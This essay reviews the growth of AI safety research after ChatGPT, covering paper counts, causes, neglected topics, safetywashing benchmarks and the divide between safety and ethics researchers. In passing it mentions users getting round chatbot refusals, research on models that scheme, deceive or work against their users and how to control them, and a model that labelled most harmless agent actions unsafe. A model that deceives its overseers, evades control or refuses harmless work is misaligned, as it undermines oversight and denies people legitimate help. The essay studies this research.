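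Ethics is also an imperfect comparison because ChatGPT affected it too. Fairness researchers began testing chatbots for bias. If this raised the number of ethics papers, the gap between the fields understates ChatGPT's effect on safety research. Some researchers may also have moved from ethics to safety, which would make the gap overstate that effect.

### A surge across AI research

AI research of all kinds sped up after ChatGPT. Maganur and Kejriwal collected the papers listed under artificial intelligence on the preprint server arXiv, including many whose main category was something else. The number rose from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025, growing by 18% in 2022, 48% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 36% in 2025.

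The study has no comparison group and covers only one year of growth before ChatGPT, so it can't show how much of the surge would have happened anyway. The breakdown by main category helps a little in estimating this.

| Main category | Growth in 2022 | Growth in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 20% | 92% |
| Computer vision | 26% | 48% |
| Machine learning | 16% | 32% |

Research on language sped up the most, as expected if language models were responsible. But growth in the other two categories also roughly doubled, and much of that research has no direct connection to chatbots.

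The study is mainly about whether universities and companies write more papers together. This could help show how language models could have caused the growth, because joint papers should have become more common if academics needed a company's help to study the new models.

Larger teams are more likely to include both kinds of researcher by chance, so Maganur and Kejriwal divided the actual share of joint papers by the share they would expect if authors teamed up at random. Suppose 80% of authors work at universities and 20% at companies. The chance that a random team of five includes both is

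1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ = 0.67

If only 20% of such papers are joint, the index is 0.20/0.67, or about 0.3. The real index was usually between 0.23 and 0.37, with no lasting rise. Maganur and Kejriwal interpret the low values as a deep divide between universities and companies. This is doubtful because people mostly write papers with colleagues from their own workplace, and hardly any field would have teams that are close to random.

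After the researchers estimated where authors with missing affiliations worked, papers from universities alone and from companies alone had both grown about 3.5-fold since 2021. This fits the idea that cheap access let people study language models without a partner in industry. But the data cover AI research in general, and the program that sorted the papers could not identify where the authors worked for 37% of the 2025 papers.

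### Llama, GPT-4 and earlier models

Meta released Llama less than three months after ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-4 a few weeks later. Both came out before the NeurIPS deadline in May 2023, so a yearly count of conference papers can't separate the effects of the three models.

The subjects of the papers are better evidence of how much of the growth ChatGPT explains. Interpretability and alignment training make up 53% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers, and research on either usually requires access to a model's weights. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT's weights, so most of this research must have used other models. Developers were already releasing open-weight language models before ChatGPT came out. Meta, for example, released the OPT family to researchers in May 2022.

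Language models alone had not been enough to start a boom before ChatGPT. Researchers could pay to use GPT-3 from 2020, yet safety's share of papers rose only from 0.7% to 1.0% over the next two years. GPT-3 was less capable than ChatGPT, and its original version had no safety training for anyone to attack. ChatGPT refused some requests, and users quickly found ways around the refusals. This made many people aware of a problem that researchers could start working on immediately.

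### Field-building

Funders and training programmes had been trying to expand safety research for years before ChatGPT. The projections already include the effect of these efforts at its earlier pace, so the efforts could explain the papers above the trend only if their effect accelerated. Some acceleration is likely, because people who entered the field in 2021 and 2022 would have published their first papers in 2023 or 2024.

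Field-building by specialist organisations and funders can't have been the main cause, because most of the increase came from authors with no visible link to them. These authors still needed a reason to take up the subject in 2023 and not before, even if field-builders influenced some of them indirectly.

### Relabelled research

Some of the new safety papers may continue older research that wasn't counted as safety, since Silva and Oduro count attacks on chatbots as safety research but not attacks on image classifiers.

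Interpretability is a rough test of how much this matters, because the rule about attacks doesn't affect it. Interpretability and monitoring grew more than sevenfold as a share of all papers between 2020 and 2025, and moving robustness research to another category can't explain that growth.

Interpretability papers are also hard to classify, because a method for explaining one prediction of a narrow model counts as reliability rather than safety. Roytburg and Miller put explainability papers in a separate group. Silva and Oduro looked up 344 of these papers in their own data and found 19% in the safety class and 45% in reliability. The two teams' classifications agreed for 97% of the FAccT papers they had both classified, but for only 37% of those from NeurIPS, which published more papers than any other conference in the count.

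Relabelling therefore inflates the apparent growth rate by an amount nobody has measured. But language models can also cause relabelling, so the two explanations partly overlap. If a researcher switches from studying image classifiers to studying chatbots because chatbots now exist, language models caused the switch, even though the field gained a paper but no new researcher.

### Papers that AI helped to write

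ChatGPT could also have increased the number of papers by making them easier to write. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) used two detectors to look for AI-written text in the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers. One estimates the AI-written share of a whole collection from the adjectives it contains. The other, a commercial program called Pangram, checks each text separately.

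They first tested Pangram and the adjective method on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all written before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of them. The adjective method flagged 1.9% of ordinary research papers and 13.1% of reviews (including surveys and position papers), so they corrected its later estimates.

| Computer science papers | Detector | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research | Adjectives | 6.2% | 18.9% |
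| Ordinary research | Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |
| Reviews | Adjectives | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Reviews | Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |

Methods based on particular words are becoming less reliable. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that well-known AI-style words became rarer in abstracts from April 2024, soon after many researchers noticed them. This may be one reason the adjective method shows a smaller increase than Pangram.

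Most of the growth in safety papers remains unexplained even under an extreme assumption. If Pangram's 23.3% applied to the conferences and none of the flagged papers would exist without AI, the 744 safety papers of 2025 would fall to about 570, still far above both projections. The assumption is extreme because many authors only use AI to polish their English.

AI-assisted writing would also have to be more common in safety research than elsewhere to raise safety's share, but the figures by subject suggest the opposite. The estimated AI-written share was 20.2% in Computers and Society, a category that includes much fairness research, compared with 9.9% in machine learning and 8.8% in language processing. If easier writing had caused the growth, ethics should have grown faster than safety. However, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports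 more AI-modified text in crowded research areas, and language model safety has become one.

Detectors applied to abstracts also can't measure how much AI helps with code and experiments. That help has grown a lot since 2024 and may matter more than help with writing.

The total number of papers has grown quickly. arXiv received 24,226 in October 2024, the busiest month of the seven years that *Human-LLM Coevolution* covers. On 1 October 2026 the server limited each submitter to two papers a month, and its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 74% more than in October 2024. But safety's share of conference papers rose most sharply in 2024, before most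 of this increase.

In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting unpublished reviews and position papers in computer science, which could distort future comparisons between safety and ethics research. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that such papers make up 49% of the Computers and Society category but only 6% of machine learning. A count of preprints could therefore show a fall in ethics research caused entirely by the rule.

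### What to credit to ChatGPT

Earlier growth and larger conferences would have produced 186 to 339 (25% to 46%) of the 744 safety papers at the three main conferences in 2025. ChatGPT and the other new models aren't needed to explain these papers, except to the extent that the models helped the conferences grow. The other 405 to 558 papers must be due to changes after 2022.

Language models in general probably account for most of the growth. Nearly all of it was in research that needs a model to test, and much of that research needs a model whose internals outsiders can inspect. Alarm about AI, increased funding and the relabelling of existing work explain some of the rest, but language models helped cause all three.

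ChatGPT's contribution was probably to make the growth happen sooner. Google had demonstrated a chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, and Anthropic had built an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, another company would probably have soon released something similar.

How much of the growth ChatGPT explains depends on how much later the same growth would have happened without it. With a delay of one year, safety's share in 2025 might have been 4.2%, as it was in 2024. That would have meant about 509 papers, so ChatGPT would account for 235 of the year's 744 safety papers. With a delay of two years, the share would have been 1.5%, and ChatGPT would account for about 557 papers, or three quarters of the total. The paper counts can't show which delay is more realistic, but under either assumption ChatGPT's contribution would shrink once growth in safety's share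 slowed.

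## What the new research covers and what it leaves out

The public warnings of 2023 were about AI systems that might escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Few of the new conference papers study those dangers directly. In Silva and Oduro's count, 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) are mainly about one of the four topics in the table. The count limited to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR includes more of these papers, but still not many.

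| Topic | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2019–mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming and deception by models | 14 | 34 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 55 |
| Control of untrusted models | 2 | 9 |
| Biological risk | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 28 (1.3%) | 101 (4.3%) |

Control means using a model safely even if it may be working against its users, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check the code it writes.

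### How much of the gap is real

Both counts give each paper one main topic, so the table misses some relevant work. For example, a method for detecting lies from a model's activations would probably be counted under interpretability. The more important question is how much research on these topics appears outside conferences.

Much of the research on dangerous capabilities appears outside the conference papers that Silva and Oduro counted. They left out the special tracks where researchers publish new tests, and companies report most of their own results in system cards. Tests for dangerous capabilities made up 11% of the 80 company safety papers from 2022 to mid-2024, compared with 0.5% of the conference papers. Work on biological risk is especially likely to be missing, because a detailed account of how a chatbot helped with a pathogen could be dangerous to publish, and few reviewers at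 a machine-learning conference could judge the biology. The single paper in the table is therefore a poor guide to how much work exists.

Neglect better explains the shortage of research on control. The same set of company papers included none on control, and much of the work comes from a few specialist groups such as Redwood Research. The field is also new, since Redwood published its first major paper on control at the end of 2023. Neglect probably explains only part of the shortage of research on deception.

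Even after a large correction, these four topics would have far fewer papers than interpretability. If the ten conferences had published only a tenth of all the papers on the four topics, the true total would be about 280, compared with 761 conference papers on interpretability. Some of that interpretability research may turn out to be the best way to catch a deceptive model, but most of it hasn't yet been tested for that purpose.

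### Evidence about people

Safety papers also rely on a narrow range of evidence. Silva and Oduro recorded the types of methods and evidence mentioned in each abstract, and counted a paper under each type it mentioned.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
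| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Ethics researchers don't study people very often either, but they do so about ten times as often as safety researchers.

Silva and Oduro also checked whether each abstract mentioned, even in one sentence, a harm that AI does to people or social groups. Only 11% of safety abstracts did, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The safety figure hardly changed as the field grew, but it varied by topic, from 2% for interpretability to 22% for red-teaming and 46% for the few papers on auditing.

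The coding rule explains part of this gap. Referring only to catastrophic risk, or to "harmful content" in general, did not count as mentioning harm to people. An abstract about stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas might therefore not count, even though the research is obviously meant to protect people.

Silva and Oduro think the gap has a deeper cause. They draw on the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats white, middle-class men as if they stood for all of humanity. In their view, people in AI safety do the same when they decide which harms are catastrophes and which are only "bias". They point to the safety policies of AI companies, which set out when a model is too dangerous to release without more safeguards. Most of these policies have triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for racial discrimination, however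 widespread. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Because the policies influence which tests researchers build, Silva and Oduro expect the omission to spread.

The researchers accept that they found little about race under safety partly because their own definitions put social bias in language models under ethics. But they also used three measures that do not depend on how they classified a paper: how often safety papers mention race, which words abstracts use for racial harm, and where race-focused papers appear.

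This answer is only partly convincing. How often safety papers mention race depends on which papers count as safety. The vocabulary measure is better, but the language model that assessed the vocabulary was given each paper's class, which may have influenced the results. The place of publication is independent of how papers are classified, and race-focused papers are rare at the conferences where most safety research appears. But that shows a gap in mainstream machine learning as a whole, not only in safety research.

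A team that tests a toxic-language filter only with an automated score could easily miss that the filter works badly for speakers of African American English, and nearly all safety papers use automated scores. This practical part of their argument doesn't depend on Wynter or on the definitions.

### Safetywashing

Another problem with those scores is that many supposed safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety.

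They looked for such tests by comparing 26 chat models. First they gave each model a capability score based on twelve ordinary benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical questions. The score is a weighted sum:

capability of model *i* = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂

Here *z* is the model's result on one benchmark, rescaled so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. The weights *w* come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. That combination captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

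They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. When there are no ties, this measure, Spearman's correlation, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of models. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0.

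The table shows some of the results. A higher score always means a safer model, so a positive correlation means that more capable models look safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular falsehoods | 0.81 |
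| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By that standard, TruthfulQA measures capability better than many capability benchmarks do. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability.

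The choice of formula alone can turn a safety test into a capability test. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always gives its confidence as 90%, while another is right 60% of the time and always gives 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their stated confidence matches how often they are right. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.09 against the second's 0.24 because it is more accurate. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

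Scores on most of the bias tests were not strongly correlated with capability, so this comparison reflects fairly well on fairness research. One exception is the set of BBQ questions where the story supplies the fact needed to answer. Their correlation with capability was 0.77, because answering them mostly requires careful reading. BBQ includes these questions for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported results on them as a measure of safety.

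This matters for the paper counts because they rely on titles and abstracts. If a team trains a model to answer questions more accurately and calls the result "truthfulness", a classifier can't detect that the model only became more knowledgeable. Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers have a motive to label work this way when funders want safety research, and that companies have one when they want to look responsible. Nobody has measured how many papers this affects. Alignment training and scalable oversight, two areas where scores on the standard benchmarks correlated with capability, make up 23% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted. Many of those papers will be sound, because comparing two training methods on the same model holds much of its ability constant.

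### Objections and later tests

When members of the team summarised their results online in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a reader objected that the test describes the history of AI more than it describes the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable, and their developers have also done more safety work on them, so capability and safety would rise together even if neither caused the other. Picking models with strong safety training could also lower the correlation.

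One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show cause and may not hold for future models, but defended them as a starting point for finding out which problems will remain as models improve. This is a more modest and better use of the test. Truthfulness may still be important when the correlation is high, but ordinary progress will probably improve the score anyway, so safety researchers might do more good elsewhere.

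A high capability score doesn't mean a model is safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is far better than GPT-2 at most tasks but could be judged less safe, because GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon.

In a July 2026 follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and classifies each as safe or unsafe. The link with capability depended on how the researchers scored the answers. The usual score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly classified as safe had a correlation of only 0.16.

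The usual score has a worse flaw. It is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time, without reading anything, is right 52.7% of the time (a precision of 0.527) and finds every unsafe record (a recall of 1), so

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that.

Safety rankings also differed between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But on R-Judge it classified 96% of the harmless records as unsafe, the worst result. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it wasn't capable enough to finish the tasks.

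Wang and colleagues also give a good reason to be careful with small samples. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between these two measures of safety (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (0.02). The original safetywashing study used 26 models, which is better but still not many. If they were a random sample, a measured correlation of 0.33 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. This uncertainty matters little for the very high correlations, but it makes "low" and "moderate" ones hard to tell apart.

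There is also evidence that some safety research adds something that ordinary progress would not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have.

### How separate the two communities are

Safety and ethics researchers could correct some of each other's blind spots, but they rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller measured this with homophily, the share of collaborations that join two people from the same group.

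Suppose there are ten collaborations, of which five are between two safety researchers, three are between two ethics researchers, and two are between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Homophily is 80%, because eight of the ten are between researchers in the same field. Of the seven collaborations that involve a safety researcher, five stay within safety (71%). Of the five that involve an ethics researcher, three stay within ethics (60%).

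The real figures were 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If people had picked partners at random, the overall figure would have been about 51%, given the sizes of the two groups, so the separation is more than chance. It may also be fairly normal, since two medical specialties might be similarly separated.

The 83.1% figure probably overstates the divide. The three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation excludes everyone who has worked on both subjects, about half of the authors in the network. That would leave out the people most likely to connect the two fields.

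Roytburg and Miller report that a few papers supply most of the links between safety and ethics research, but their detailed results appear to describe authors instead of papers. The top 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that joined a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. In most networks of this kind, a few very prolific people are on most of the shortest chains, so this is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

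Chain lengths are more informative. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when labels were assigned at random, a real but not huge gap. Pairs of ethics researchers were slightly less likely to reach each other within five steps (15.0%) than safety–ethics pairs were.

### Distraction and scope

Roytburg and Miller trace the divide to two complaints. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is harming now, and delays justice for them until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. Some prominent people have made this distraction argument easy to believe. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that once humanity is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter".

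The argument includes several claims that need separate evidence. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

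This is good evidence about how ordinary people react to headlines, but it doesn't show how funders and ministers divide limited budgets. Ethics research kept its share of a growing total of papers, so paper counts don't show it being crowded out. It is more plausible that concern about catastrophic risks has diverted funding. The largest private funder of safety research now filters out proposals for new organisations unless they concern catastrophic risks, although nobody knows whether its donors would otherwise have paid for fairness research.

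Engineers, on the other side, complain that ethics researchers make demands, such as "justice" or "inclusivity", that nobody can turn into a change to a model. This complaint, known as the scoping argument, is fair to some work on governance and participation but not to fairness research as a whole, much of which consists of exact definitions and measured error rates. Safety researchers also have vague goals, such as "human values", which are no easier to program than "justice".

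In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) propose settling the dispute by defining safety more broadly. They reviewed the research literature and found much safety work on practical problems with present systems. They argue that tying the field to extinction risk puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and could lead people who doubt that risk to resist safety measures in general.

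A broader definition might well bring in more people. Roytburg and Miller suggest shared tests, such as one that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats groups equally. But broad labels can hide gaps. If a count put robustness, fairness and control under one heading, the total could be high even if only two of the papers were about control. Silva and Oduro have the opposite worry, that safety researchers would absorb research on race without changing their idea of what matters.

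### Whether research keeps pace with AI

Stanford HAI concluded in 2026 that work on responsible AI was "not keeping pace with the speed of AI deployment". It based this mainly on what companies report, rather than on a comparison between research and technology.

Stanford HAI looked at seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers published scores on the usual tests of ability. For nine tests of fairness, security and similar properties, most scores were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. Stanford HAI adds that companies do test these properties internally. The lack of results that outsiders can compare is a real problem, but it does not show a lack of research.

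Its other evidence is weaker, because neither rising incident reports nor falling transparency scores measure how much research there is.

Most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a standard collection of safety tests. These scores are too close together to be much help in judging which models are safer. High scores also don't mean the safety problems are solved, since deliberate attacks lowered the scores of nearly every model on a different benchmark.

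Academic research is also slow. Wang and colleagues published their audit in July 2026, and every model in it dated from 2024 or 2025. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies that test AI in applied fields, finds that researchers' reporting hasn't kept up with the growing number of versions and settings of each model. Researchers have to check whether a safety result about an old model still holds for a new one.

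Frontier safety papers are a growing share of AI papers. Whether 6.4% of conference papers is enough depends on how hard the problems are, which can't be measured by counting papers. It would help to know how long outsiders take to find a model's main weaknesses after its release, and how long it then takes someone to fix them, but nobody seems to track either. Most of the fastest outside work, such as the tests METR ran on Claude Mythos 5.1 in ten working days, doesn't appear in the paper counts.
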